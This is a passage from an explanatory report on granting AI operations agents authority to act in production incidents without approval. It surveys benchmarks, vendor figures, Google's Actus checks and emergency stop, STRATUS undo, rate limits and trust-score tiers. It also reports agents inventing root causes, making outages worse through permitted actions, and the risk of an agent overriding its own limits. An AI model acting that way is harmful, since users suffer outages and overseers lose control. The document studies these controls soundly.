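| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

Cognition ran the Devin Oncall tests itself and took the other scores from SREGym's public leaderboard. According to Rachleff and colleagues, the leaderboard also lists a score of 100% for a competitor's agent, CloudThinker, using GPT-6 Astra. This makes favourable testing a less likely explanation for Cognition's result. The agents built around the models also changed, so the improvement is not all due to the models.

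These scores can't be compared directly with those for the full 90 problems. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 scored 45.1% on the small set and its predecessor scored 60.7% on the full set, so the small set may well be harder. Even so, judging current agents by the spring results will underestimate them. An agent with a perfect score on 17 faults could still fail several percent of the time, which is enough to matter in the break-even formula.

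Clark and colleagues themselves treat a high SREGym score as necessary but not sufficient for access to production. Their largest application has 40 services, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands. Rachleff and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own product's perfect score, writing that agents investigating real production systems still stop at the first plausible cause and that engineers have to tell them to dig deeper. Devin Oncall has a second agent that checks the reasoning for this kind of error, such as blaming a release only because it was recent.

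### Diagnosis in real incidents

Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes using language models in real incidents in a conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?* He rates them as superhuman at reading logs and traces, but finds that they still struggle to tell causation from correlation when looking for a root cause. He doesn't think automated agents can replace human judgment yet. Anthropic makes Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. His account is based on his own experience rather than measurements, and models have improved since.

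This confusion matters more for some actions than for others. An agent that mistakes a retry storm for a rush of new customers may add capacity that doesn't help, whereas it needs only a reasonable suspicion of the last release to roll it back.

Models also score lower on benchmarks built to resemble real investigations than on SREGym-Lite. Traversal, which sells operations agents, built *ORCA-Bench* with researchers at Cornell Tech and Columbia. The benchmark has 1,079 incidents and 50 gigabytes of telemetry. The best models identified the root cause 25% of the time, and models invented an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. An invented cause could be worse than no answer, because an agent with write authority might act on it.

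In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested models on a version of ITBench that scores only whether a model names the root cause. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. The scores are low partly because of how answers are marked. According to a post on Hugging Face, a model loses points if it names anything else alongside the true cause, even a symptom that occurred at the same time. Such an answer might still lead to the right restart or rollback.

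Resolve AI, another vendor, published figures in November 2026 for SRE-1, a model it trained to find the causes of alerts. According to the company's press release in Business News This Week, single investigations succeeded 38.8% of the time on 49 difficult production cases, up from 6.9% before training. Combining five investigations matched the strongest frontier model the company tested, at lower cost. In a separate test on 178 production alerts, Resolve AI's full product solved about twice as many as general-purpose coding agents did. The company chose the cases and ran both tests.

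All four tests measure only diagnosis. Their results are not a reliable basis for estimating a mitigation rate, because agents in SREGym repaired many faults they had misdiagnosed and failed to repair some they had diagnosed correctly.

### Why resolution rates can't be compared

The same press release says Resolve AI's agent handles up to 80% of paged alerts without escalating to a person. This includes alerts the agent closes. In the incident.io benchmark report, companies received 11 to 34 alerts for every incident they accepted as real. If each of those alerts had paged someone, an agent could have handled 91 to 97% of them without mitigating anything, by passing one alert per real incident to an engineer and correctly closing the rest.

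That would still be useful, because engineers would sleep better. But it provides no evidence about restarts or rollbacks, and it can hide a serious error, since an agent that closed every alert without investigating it would count as handling 100%. To judge the 80%, a customer would also need to know how many real incidents the agent closed by mistake.

The press release also reports up to 95% accuracy on root causes, but "up to" describes the best result rather than a typical one. That figure and the 38.8% could both be true, because the 95% comes from customers using the full product on whatever alerts they had, while the 38.8% is for one investigation by the model on cases chosen for difficulty. A company with mostly routine alerts should expect much higher accuracy than one that has already automated its routine incidents.

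Operators' own figures have similar limits. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair routers, switches and other network equipment for a large cloud provider, evidently Microsoft, where Malik works. For well-understood failures, which have written procedures, the agents resolve more than 90% of incidents on their own. They escalate when their confidence is low or an incident looks new. An operator can raise a rate like this by narrowing the list of supported failures, without improving the agents.

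| Source | Rate | Out of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve AI's press release | Up to 80% | Paged alerts | No escalation to a person |
| Salesforce team, quoted in the same release | More than 70% | Paging alerts during a trial | Agent closed the alert |
| AngelList, according to Rachleff and colleagues | 50% | Incidents | Agent handled the incident from start to finish |
| Malik | More than 90% | Well-understood network failures | Resolved without a person |
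| Clark and colleagues, Claude Code without noise | 75.6% | Runs on 90 injected faults | Fault gone and system healthy |

Someone other than the seller or operator checked the outcome only in the last row. The rates don't show that Malik's agents (90%) are better than Claude Code or that Devin Oncall (50%) is worse than Resolve AI's product. Of the first four rates, AngelList's may be the hardest to achieve, because it counts incidents rather than alerts and isn't limited to familiar failures.

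Vendors also advertise shorter repair times, but other changes can produce those. At the game company Krafton, which does not let AI act alone in incidents, average time to repair fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, according to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*. Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credits years of work on how the company responds to incidents. Resolve AI's customers report a tenfold improvement, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of it is due to the agent.

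Outside checks are scarce for other vendors as well. In June 2026 Datadog, which sells monitoring software, announced several agents meant to detect and repair faults. TechTarget's *DASH 2026* (2026) observed that nobody outside the company yet had data on the quality of the fixes or how often they finish without human help. In October Datadog released Scout 1.0, a model that investigates alerts before an engineer starts work (Sugue, 2026, *Datadog launches Scout 1.0 for production issue checks*). Clark and colleagues note that Datadog published SREGym results for Scout, so it can at least be compared with other systems on the same faults.

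### The missing harmful-action rate

None of these success rates gives p, the chance that an action makes the service worse. Suppose two agents each choose rollbacks that work 80% of the time. The first agent's failed rollbacks have no effect, but half of the second agent's make the outage worse, so p is 10% for the second agent. With the other figures from the earlier example, acting at once is worth $9,600 for either agent. Approval is worth nothing for the first and $14,400 for the second. A benchmark that reports only success would rank the agents equally, although the company should require approval only for the second.

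The failures in SREGym probably include both harmless and harmful ones. Raising a memory limit that was already high enough wastes time but is unlikely to do harm, while restarting healthy programs during an overload could prolong it. Clark and colleagues do not count how often a failed run left the application worse than the injected fault had. Claude Code failed to mitigate in about 24% of runs without noise, so the share of those runs that ended in harm could be anything from zero to about 24%.

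Agents may also cause harm in runs that count as successful, because the test checks the system only after the agent has finished. An agent that broke a second service and then repaired it would still pass, even though in production that service's users would have had an outage.

Every SREGym problem also contains a real fault, so some change is always needed. But engineers changed nothing in nearly half of the serious incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied. An agent that always restarts something could do well on SREGym while making many needless changes in production. The background noise only partly tests whether an agent recognizes when to change nothing, because it always appears alongside a real fault.

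Malik's agents acted when no action was needed in less than 5% of cases, and none of those cases had an effect that customers could see. This is evidence that a mistaken action need not be harmful, at least when other software checks each action first. The 5% covers only unnecessary actions, although Malik elsewhere defines a false positive as an action that was unnecessary or incorrect. He gives no rate for cases where something was wrong and the agent chose a bad fix, so his results don't provide a full rate of harmful actions.

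Malik also reports "zero critical incidents", but not how many actions the agents took or exactly how long they ran. That result would be impressive over 50,000 actions but would mean very little over 50. He attributes it to safety checks, which he says stopped every potentially harmful action from reaching production without proper verification. He doesn't publish the number of actions those checks stopped, which would be a good estimate of p among the agents' proposals. He says only that automatic rollbacks followed "a small percentage" of attempts.

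Researchers could measure harm with the tools they already have. SREGym already uses the share of successful user requests to decide whether an application has recovered. Recording that share throughout each run, and comparing it with runs in which nobody intervened, would show how many failed requests an agent added or prevented. Adding a few problems with noise but no fault would show how often agents change something when they should wait.

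## Checks, limits and undo around an unapproved action

A company can limit the damage from any one of its agent's proposals even if it doesn't know how often they would do harm. In the break-even formula, some controls lower p by stopping harmful proposals before they run, and others lower H by keeping a harmful action small or reversing it quickly. At L3, these controls have to replace the approver. Most take seconds, so the company keeps nearly all the time it saved by skipping approval.

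### One traffic drain at Google

Google's AI Operator sends each production change it wants to make to a separate service, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues call Actus, instead of running commands on production itself. Actus decides whether to allow the change and, if so, makes it. Google can therefore replace the model behind the agent without changing the checks. Agents also have their own identities and get access only when they need it, so an agent given a bad prompt can't use every permission its developers hold.

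Suppose a video service runs in five equal cells, each at 50% of capacity at 3 a.m. Requests to one cell start to fail. AI Operator attributes the failures to a network fault there and decides to drain the cell. The service and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the white paper.

The agent first gets a filtered list from Actus of the tools it may use, which here includes draining traffic and adding capacity. It chooses to drain traffic and submits a request called EvaluateAction. Actus fills in the missing details and turns the request into an exact plan for this cell. It then does a dry run, which predicts the plan's effects without changing anything. Here, one cell would lose its traffic and the other four would rise to 62.5%.

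Actus also checks that the action targets an open incident and that no other action conflicts with it. If somebody had already drained a second cell, this drain would push the remaining three to 83%. For drains, Google's tooling checks that the other cells have room and enforces a global limit on how often agents and engineers may drain cells.

The last check is Google's risk score, which is based on deployments in progress, other active incidents, the time of day and how much of its allowed downtime the service has used. At 3 a.m. the score is low, so Actus drains the cell and polls the infrastructure until the drain has succeeded or failed. A successful drain only means that the traffic has moved, so AI Operator waits for a set period and checks the alert again to find out whether the incident is over.

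At 8 p.m., five cells might each be at 75% of capacity, and draining one would take the other four to 94%. If the risk score is too high, or production is behaving abnormally, Actus downgrades the request from L3 to L2, so it holds the drain and asks an engineer to approve it.

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Commands Google has not opened to agents | The right tool on the wrong target |
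| Dry run | Invalid commands; plans that affect more than intended | Effects that appear only under live traffic, such as a retry storm |
| Open incident | Changes with no incident behind them | The wrong change in a real incident |
| Concurrent actions | Two drains at once | Changes made outside the service, for example by an autoscaler |
| Capacity | Drains the other cells have no room for | Requests that crash whichever cell receives them |
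| Risk score | Ordinary actions at a bad moment | Dangers the score does not measure |

None of these checks tests whether the diagnosis is right. If the network is healthy and a particular kind of request is crashing the program, the drain can pass all six checks and still spread the crashes to four more cells. The checks can reject actions that would be dangerous whatever the cause of the incident, but the agent still has to identify the cause correctly.

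A dry run is most useful for catching a selection that is too large. *Help protect your datacenters with safety constraints* (Perot and Schulman, 2018) describes how a Google engineer tried to send one rack of machines for disk erasure. The rack was part of the company's content delivery network, which keeps copies of content close to users, and a bug in the query selected every machine in the network. Users' queries slowed down, and the manual clean-up took two days. A dry run would have listed all the machines, but a person or an automated check would still have had to compare that list with the one rack the engineer meant.

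In STRATUS, the research prototype, the agent itself reads the result of the dry run and decides whether to continue. An agent that has misunderstood the system may misread the result in the same way, so Google's separate checker seems the better design.

The open-incident check is weakest when several things are broken at once, because an agent can then link almost any change to some open incident. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of running applications for 90 minutes and injected about sixty faults in the first hour. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one active fault.

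### When the service asks a person after all

The downgrade to L2 sends the engineer fewer requests than requiring approval for every action would, and it should send her the riskier ones. But other active incidents and a nearly exhausted downtime allowance both count towards the risk, and both are typical of a serious outage. The agent may therefore have to wait for approval when delay does the most harm.

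A risk score used to decide when an agent needs approval should include the cost of waiting as well as the chance of harm. In the original rollback example, acting at once was worth $8,400 and waiting for approval was worth $7,200. If a worse outage doubles both the cost per minute and the chance of harm, those values become $16,800 and $14,400, so acting at once is still better. But a score based only on the chance of harm would rise from 5% to 10%, well above the original break-even point of 5.8%, and the agent would have to wait for approval.

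A large outage may also trigger many downgrades at once, and an engineer with thirty requests on her screen will not read each one carefully. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands after seeing many requests.

The white paper gives no formula for the risk score and doesn't report how many requests Actus blocked or downgraded, so nobody outside Google can tell how far Actus lowers p.

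Engineers can also use an emergency stop, which Google calls the "Red Button", to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission across the whole fleet. Revoking L3 is the mildest option, since agents can still investigate and propose.

Pausing an action does not undo the steps already taken. An agent might update a program by stopping all its copies, changing the version and starting them again. If someone pauses the agent after the first step, no copies are running. The engineer then needs a list of half-finished actions and a way to complete or reverse each one.

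The button also does nothing until a person realizes that the automation is causing damage. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers turned off the automatic failovers more than two and a half hours after monitoring detected the load-balancer failures. Those engineers were already working on the outage, and a lone on-call engineer who is asleep at night might take longer to respond.

### Undoing whatever makes things worse

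STRATUS relies less on predicting whether an action is safe. It tries the action, measures the result and reverses it if the system is worse off. Chen and colleagues call this rule Transactional No-Regression. It needs a number for how bad the present state s is, which they define as

μ(s) = w1·A + w2·V + w3·L.

A is the number of active alerts. V is the number of violated service-level agreements, which are promises to customers about speed or availability. L is lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive. Severity is infinite if the whole system is down.

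Before making changes, the mitigation agent takes a lock that keeps STRATUS's other agents from changing anything. It records the current state and runs up to 20 commands as one transaction. It then measures severity again. If severity is no higher than before the first command, the changes stay. If severity has risen or the system has crashed, another agent reverses the commands, starting with the last.

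Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with invented severities, including these three:

| Plan | Severity before, during and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine and rebalance it | 12 → 18 → 9 | Kept at 9 |
| Stop a program, update it, start three copies | 15 → 22 → 11 | Kept at 11 |
| The same steps with a faulty version | 15 → 24 → 30 | Undone to 15 |

All three plans raise severity at first, by 50%, 47% and 60% respectively, because the agent has to take something out of service before repairing it. An agent that gave up at the first increase would abandon the two good plans along with the bad one, so the rule applies only at the end of the transaction.

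The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose severity is 15 when the agent starts. If the agent keeps a transaction, severity can't be higher than it was before the transaction, and if the agent undoes it, severity returns to its earlier level. Severity is therefore still at most 15 after any number of transactions.

Undo also helps agents find a fix, especially when failed attempts leave changes behind. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, STRATUS solved nine of 13 mitigation problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark. Without undo, each new attempt started with the damage left by the last one, and the agent solved three. With only one attempt allowed, it solved two. On ITBench, however, it solved nine of 18 problems with or without undo, because restarts alone often cleared the alerts.

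### Undo that is not exact

The guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. STRATUS comes close for settings. Kubernetes continually adjusts the system to match a stored description of what should be running, so the undo agent can put the old description back. STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves it to a backup volume.

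But restoring a description does not restore everything that was running. After the faulty update in the third plan, STRATUS can bring back three copies of the old version, but they start with empty memory. If the database can't cope with three empty caches, severity will not return to 15. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult for state inside applications and effects on outside systems.

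*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must already have the authority to write it back, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A public service will almost never meet the last requirement. While a faulty version runs, customers may receive wrong prices or pay twice, and a rollback does not refund them.

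Some actions can be undone only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a command shell run by a language model, suggests that every call to an outside service should return the conditions for undoing it, including any deadline. An operations agent would need that information before acting. If it has ten minutes to reverse a change but waits fifteen to see whether the change worked, it can no longer undo it.

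Few research systems deal with checks, limits or undo for unapproved actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run over long periods, found some way to roll back in 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to reverse effects on the outside world.

A company may also want to inspect the undo procedure before it needs to use it. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, points out that STRATUS builds its undo path from the commands it has just run, so people can audit the rollback only afterwards. Google engineers quoted by InfoQ (2026) describe generated playbooks that can include both the command and instructions for checking the change and rolling it back. A person or a program could examine those instructions before the command runs.

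### Other people changing the system

The lock in STRATUS covers only its own agents, so an engineer, an autoscaler or a release system can still change production during a transaction. Chen and colleagues list concurrent writers as a limitation.

Suppose the agent records that a program has ten copies and starts a transaction. An engineer sees the load rising and increases the number to thirty. Severity then goes up for an unrelated reason, so the agent undoes its work and restores the recorded ten copies, removing the capacity the engineer just added.

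Waghmare and Sufi reproduced the same problem with text files. When someone else had edited a file after the agent, restoring the agent's saved copy erased the later work. A method that compared the versions kept both people's changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to settle. In a small database, removing a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added later. The database then matched its saved starting state, so a check against that state would have passed despite the lost row. These were local tests by two authors at a small company, but the mechanism does not depend on scale.

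An operations agent should compare the current state with the state it left before it undoes anything. If somebody has changed the same setting since, it should stop and ask. This makes automatic undo least available in large incidents, when many people are making changes.

A related gap in the proof is that an outage can get worse while the agent is only reading, for example when a queue fills up. The proof treats severity as constant during this time because reading changes nothing. The rule limits only the harm the agent adds, so severity can still pass 15 for other reasons. If that happens during a transaction, the agent may undo a change that was helping.

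### A severity score that misses the harm

STRATUS undoes a harmful action only if the action raises its severity score. Suppose the weights are 1 for an alert, 5 for a violated customer agreement and 2 for an unhealthy machine. Eight alerts, one violation and one unhealthy machine give 8 + 5 + 2 = 15. If an action silences five alerts but causes a second violation, the score is 3 + 10 + 2 = 15. The agent keeps the change because the score has not risen.

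Severity does not include harm that raises no alert. For example, a rollback that mishandles some orders but returns a normal response leaves severity unchanged. Chen and colleagues rightly warn that agents without undo can leave hidden side effects, such as misconfigurations that trigger no alert. But their own rule would keep those changes too, because it undoes an action only when severity rises.

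As written, the rule allows even changes that do nothing to remain. In practice, STRATUS restores the original state before trying another plan, so useless changes should not accumulate.

Before declaring success, STRATUS applies a stricter test than the severity score. The original alert must have cleared, users' requests must succeed, and the system's components must be healthy. Chen and colleagues consider each check weak by itself. A restart can clear an alert for a few minutes, and a program can run normally while returning errors. Requiring all three checks prevents many false successes, although they would still miss orders that fail silently.

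The test also has to run long enough to catch a fault that returns, such as the shop's connections leaking again after a restart. Malik's network agents monitor the equipment for a set period after a repair and roll back automatically if it gets worse. He reports that every automatic rollback recovered within its time limit, but he doesn't say how many there were.

### What users experience during a transaction

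The guarantee covers only the states between transactions. In the third plan, the agent's record starts and ends at 15, but users experienced the intermediate values of 24 and 30.

Suppose an outage has severity 15, and a failed fix raises it to 24 for two minutes while the program is stopped, 30 for five minutes while the faulty version runs, and 24 for three minutes during the undo. If harm is proportional to severity, the attempt adds 2 × 9 + 5 × 15 + 3 × 9 = 120 severity-minutes, equal to eight more minutes of the original outage. STRATUS allows nine retries, so ten failures like this would add 80 minutes' worth of harm, even though each undo returns severity to 15.

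K does not prevent this, because it limits the number of commands, not their duration or effect. Chen and colleagues chose the limit of 20 after finding that success rates levelled off at about 15 steps, not by measuring harm.

Tian and colleagues measure the harm that the guarantee does not cover. They count the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds over a whole run, then divide by the count for a run with the same faults and no agent. A score above 100% means users would have been better off without the agent. Four of the tested agents scored between 124% and 150% with the model Kimi K2.5, and between 77% and 94% with GPT-5.6 Luna. A fixed set of rules with no language model scored 111%.

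All the agents worked through software that checked the target of each change and capped the number of changes per turn. No agent attempted a forbidden operation. The agent that scored 150% directed only 1.5% of its actions at services outside its incident. Another agent using the same model directed 22% of its actions outside its incident, yet scored 87%. Using permitted commands on the right services was evidently not enough to protect users.

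The test puts agents at a disadvantage because about six faults were active at once on average, and each fault ended by itself after four to twelve minutes, which makes doing nothing look better than it would in most real outages. Each figure is an average of only three runs, one per application, so chance may explain some of the differences between agents.

A company could fix part of the problem by giving each transaction a harm budget. If the faulty update had a budget of 60 severity-minutes above the starting level, it would use 18 while the program was stopped and the other 42 in the next 2.8 minutes. The agent would then start undoing it after 4.8 minutes instead of seven. The first plan, with severity at 18 for perhaps three minutes, would use only 18 severity-minutes and finish normally. A budget allows for the short rise in severity that most repairs need, but a slow repair that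 would have worked may use up its budget just before it succeeds.

### Limits on rate and scope

Google had a central service for checking automated changes long before it had operations agents. Any program about to change a machine sends the service the target and the intended change, and the service replies yes or no with a reason. In their slides, Perot and Schulman date the service to 2009 and credit it with preventing many outages, but they give no count.

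Two of its rules are simple limits. In the examples given, one allows at most 1% of a datacenter's load balancers to be sent for decommissioning in an hour, and the other allows at most 5% of its content-delivery machines to reboot at the same time. Google had once decommissioned all its tunnelling load balancers because a script relied on data that had since changed, and they kept serving traffic only by luck. The cause was unrelated to that of the erased disks, but the same kind of limit would have contained both accidents.

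Limits like these are useful for language-model agents because they work without anyone predicting how the agent will go wrong. If a rule lets the agent remove at most 1% of the machines an hour and an engineer notices the mistake after three hours, the agent has removed at most 3%. The company can calculate this maximum in advance without knowing p.

A limit caps the damage only if it applies to everyone's changes combined. If 50 agents may each restart one copy of a shared program at a time, together they may restart 50 at once. A limit on the number of machines also fails when one small change affects every user. The policy that brought down Google's Service Control in June 2025 was a single database entry, so such a limit would not have stopped it. Limits should instead be based on the share of users or services a change can reach, although this is harder to work out than the number of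 machines.

Before each repair, Malik's system estimates how far the effects could reach. It works out which services and customers depend on the device, whether the remaining equipment can carry the load, and whether other work in progress would compound the effect. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the repair goes to a person. This catches a repair to one router while its backup is down, which a 5% limit would allow. But the estimate depends on an accurate map of the network, and if the map is missing a dependency, the system underestimates the reach of a dangerous repair.

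Google's older service could also automatically stop approving network switch upgrades if recent ones had broken switches. This catches mistakes that pass every check made in advance, but only after the first few switches have broken. It works badly when the next upgrade is approved before the damage from earlier ones appears.

Limits on commands are cruder. STRATUS blocks certain destructive operations, interactive sessions and commands chained together in a single line. In Chen and colleagues' tests, much of the benefit came from preventing hangs, which about 10% of the commands STRATUS issued would otherwise have caused. Yang and colleagues let their agent run only commands on an approved list, which is safer because it also blocks commands nobody thought of. Neither kind of list prevents a permitted restart that is a bad idea. Yang and colleagues' agent can also check the system again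 just before it makes a change, in case an earlier check is out of date.

Much of the support for these limits comes from conventional automation. Bilal and colleagues caution that a proven network checker can justify putting a safeguard on an agent, but does not show that an agent has ever worked successfully with one.

### Second attempts and escalation

Waiting before each retry keeps an agent from mistaking a slow recovery for a failure, but the waits add up. If each attempt takes five minutes and the agent then waits ten, four failed attempts take an hour. With STRATUS's limit of nine retries, the agent could keep trying for two and a half hours. That may be acceptable in a benchmark, where each problem starts with a fresh copy of the application. In production, one failed attempt is probably enough reason to wake the engineer, because the failure is evidence that the diagnosis was wrong.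 The agent can continue to investigate while she gets to her laptop.

Google's agent escalates to an engineer immediately if it can't find the root cause or if the incident is outside its permitted scope. It posts its whole investigation to the incident page, so the engineer doesn't have to start again. Malik's system escalates when confidence is low, when the incident is unfamiliar, or when an agent doesn't respond in time.

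These rules don't catch an agent that is confidently wrong. If it settles on the wrong root cause and the case looks familiar, nothing triggers an escalation until the repair has failed. For critical decisions, Malik requires several independent runs of a model to agree. This should catch an error that appears in one run out of twenty, but not one that the model makes every time.

An attached investigation can also mislead the engineer who takes over. The repair may have failed because the agent's diagnosis was wrong, and an engineer who reads that diagnosis first may be slow to consider other causes. The handover should start with what the agent changed, what it has undone and what state the system is in now. The diagnosis can come after that, with a note that a repair based on it has already failed.

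### Checks set for calm periods

Many of these controls come from routine maintenance, where refusing a change does little harm because someone can make it tomorrow, but refusing one during an outage prolongs the outage.

One rule in Perot and Schulman's slides blocks work that could affect Google's web search if the search on-call engineer has been paged recently. The rule is sensible for replacing disks, but it would block nearly every mitigation by an operations agent, because the on-call engineer has usually just been paged about the incident.

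Limits on how many machines an agent can change at once can also slow recovery. Suppose a bad release is running on every machine, rolling back each machine takes four minutes, and a rule allows only 5% of the machines to change at once. The full rollback needs 20 rounds and takes 80 minutes. Lifting the limit would cut this to four minutes, but if all the machines then restarted together, they could overload the database they read at startup, as happened at Google in June 2025.

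The measurements behind the checks can also become unreliable. In a retry storm, each request may arrive twice, so a site can appear to have no spare capacity when real demand would fit easily. The capacity check would then refuse a useful drain. A site that immediately rejects most requests does little work and can look nearly idle, so the same check might approve sending it more traffic. The company must also decide beforehand what happens if the monitoring system is down and the check gets no answer. For an unapproved action, the safer default is to hold the change and ask a person, even though this brings back the delay of waiting for approval.

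Google's older service allowed overrides for urgent work, such as installing a security fix faster than usual. An override could force an approval, disable a rule or change its limits for a particular target or kind of change. Overrides expired automatically, which matters because an engineer who lifts a limit at 4 a.m. may well forget to restore it. An agent should not be able to grant itself an override, because it could then bypass the limit.

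A company can also set separate limits for incidents in advance. In the 80-minute rollback, the agent could start with 5% of the machines and, after each healthy round, move on to another 10%, 20%, 40% and finally the remaining 25%. The five rounds would take 20 minutes, and if the rollback causes a problem that appears within four minutes, it affects only the first 5% of the machines.

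## How a track record is turned into authority

The checks around an unapproved action apply to one change at a time, so a company still has to decide which types of action should have standing permission. Most published schemes start the agent with no authority to act alone, record how it performs, and widen or narrow its permission based on the results. The schemes differ in what they record, how they score it and how quickly an agent can lose permission.

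### What goes into the record

Suppose the shop's agent has proposed 25 rollbacks of the checkout program. Engineers approved 19 unchanged and three more after correcting the version number. They rejected one, and the service recovered before they decided on the other two. If the shop counts only the rollbacks that went ahead, engineers approved 22 out of 22. If it counts every proposal, they approved 88%, and only 76% without changes. The 76% is the best guide to how the agent would do alone, because without approval it would have chosen the wrong version three times and rolled back a recovering service twice.

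Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends tracking approvals and modifications separately and keeping rejected and expired proposals in the count. She also recommends defining success separately for each class of action. For example, a restart that finishes without an error has not succeeded if the service is still down. Harm discovered later should be added to the action's original entry, as when a rollback is found a week later to have mishandled orders. Bilal and colleagues would also log overrides and emergency bypasses separately.

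The record must also identify what produced each proposal. CNCF's *What a room full of senior SREs confirmed about the trust gap* (2026), a report on a meeting of reliability engineers, lists what to save for every action: the inputs the agent saw, the policies in force, the model version, the hypotheses it rejected, the action and the outcome. Without these details, a company may change both the prompt and the model during a month and still treat that month's results as the record of a single agent.

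Approvals are poor evidence of an agent's reliability when reviewers miss dangerous commands, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore counts an agent as supervised only if the approval log shows substantive review, whatever the settings require. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) note that corrections may be rare because the agent is good or because its reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend occasional seeded checks, such as a harmful proposal planted in a practice incident.

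### Google's verified mitigations

Google compares its agents' answers with human-verified mitigations, which it calls Golden data, so that it doesn't rely on approvals alone. Agents start at L2, where an engineer approves each change. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, agents advance to L3 only for specific, bounded scenarios, after "sustained, statistically significant success rates" against the Golden data.

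Engineers produce the Golden data as part of their normal work. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, software drafts an exact description of what she did, such as which program she rolled back and to which version. She then accepts, corrects or rejects the draft. Experts also review a varied sample of incidents to add to the Golden data. Google has two other grades of label that take less work to produce. Bronze labels come from simple automatic rules, and Silver labels come from software that Google calibrates against the Golden data.

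Bad labels can distort an agent's score in either direction. Suppose an agent chooses correctly in 95% of incidents and the Bronze labels are right in 90%. If their errors are independent and they never make the same mistake, they agree in only 85.5% of incidents, so the agent looks worse than it is. But a labelling rule might identify the latest release as the cause whenever production errors follow it, and the agent might do the same. They would then agree on wrong answers, and the agent would look better than it is. This is more dangerous because the agent could be given permission it should not have.

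Google tests its agents every night on a rolling set of recent incidents. A language model grades the investigation, and ordinary software checks the final mitigation, which must match the Golden answer exactly. In the shop's incident, "roll back" would count as wrong because the answer must also name the program and the version.

Google measures precision and recall. Precision is the share of the agent's mitigations that are correct, and recall is the share of the required mitigations that it finds. Suppose 100 incidents each need a mitigation, and an agent proposes mitigations for 40 of them and gets 38 right. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 38%. An engineer would have to handle the other 60 incidents, but the agent might still be a good candidate for L3, since it is usually right when it acts.

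Exact matching can mark a good answer wrong. If a restart and a rollback would both have ended an incident, only the one the engineer chose counts as correct. This makes the test stricter than necessary, which is tolerable when the test decides whether an agent can act without approval. A mismatch also doesn't show whether the agent's action would have caused harm, so a company can't read the rate of harmful actions directly from the score.

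Once an agent is promoted to restarting a service without approval, further Golden data is harder to collect because no engineer makes a choice to compare with the agent's. Experts can review a sample of these incidents afterwards, but they will already know what the agent did and whether the alert cleared, which could influence their judgment.

Google doesn't publish the success rate it requires, how many incidents that rate is based on, or how many scenarios have passed. Some scenarios have presumably passed, since AI Operator already acts alone in minor incidents.

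### A trust score out of 100

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* gives many of the numbers that Google leaves out. It is a general template for AI agents, including those that process refunds or delete accounts, and it reports no results from operations. Each agent gets a score from 0 to 100, based on five weighted dimensions calculated over its last 50 actions.

| Dimension | Weight | What it measures |
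|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Whether the agent completed its tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Whether it respected its boundaries and used only permitted tools; signs of malicious content |
| Consistency | 20% | Whether its use of tools stays predictable |
| Compliance | 20% | Whether it reasoned before acting and kept to its guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Whether it avoided needless retries and waste |

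The score places the agent in one of four tiers. Every new agent starts in the lowest, however well it did in testing.

| Tier | Score range | Permissions | Score to enter | Demoted below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only | None | None |
| T2, Supervised | 41–70 | Write operations, with a person approving high-risk ones | 46 | 41 |
| T3, Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review | 76 | 71 |
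| T4, Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, audited afterwards | 96 | 91 |

The last two columns follow from a five-point margin. An agent must score five points above the bottom of a tier's range to enter that tier, but keeps it until its score falls below the range. This prevents an agent whose score moves between 69 and 73 from gaining and losing permissions every few actions. Promotion is slow because the score has to stay above the entry level for the entire 50-action window. The system demotes an agent immediately, whatever its total score, if its safety score drops below a separate floor or the system detects prompt injection.

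The safety floor matters because a weighted average can hide a serious weakness. In AWS's scheme, the rate at which operators reject proposals caps the safety score, so an agent with 30% rejections can score at most 70 on safety. If it scores 95 on everything else, its total is

0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90.

That score puts the agent at the top of the Trusted range. If it is at T2 and keeps this score for the whole window, it easily exceeds the 76 points needed for T3, even though operators reject nearly a third of its proposals. Only the safety floor could then prevent its promotion. The agent would fail a floor of 75 but pass a floor of 65. AWS gives no value for the floor, so the company using the template has to choose the number that matters most for this agent.

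Promotion may then raise the score further even if the agent hasn't improved. At T3 fewer actions wait for a person, so operators have fewer chances to reject them. If the rejections drop out of the 50-action window, the cap disappears and the total rises to 95, one point short of what T4 requires. AWS also feeds human overrides back into the score, which would restore some of the lost information if operators notice bad actions afterwards.

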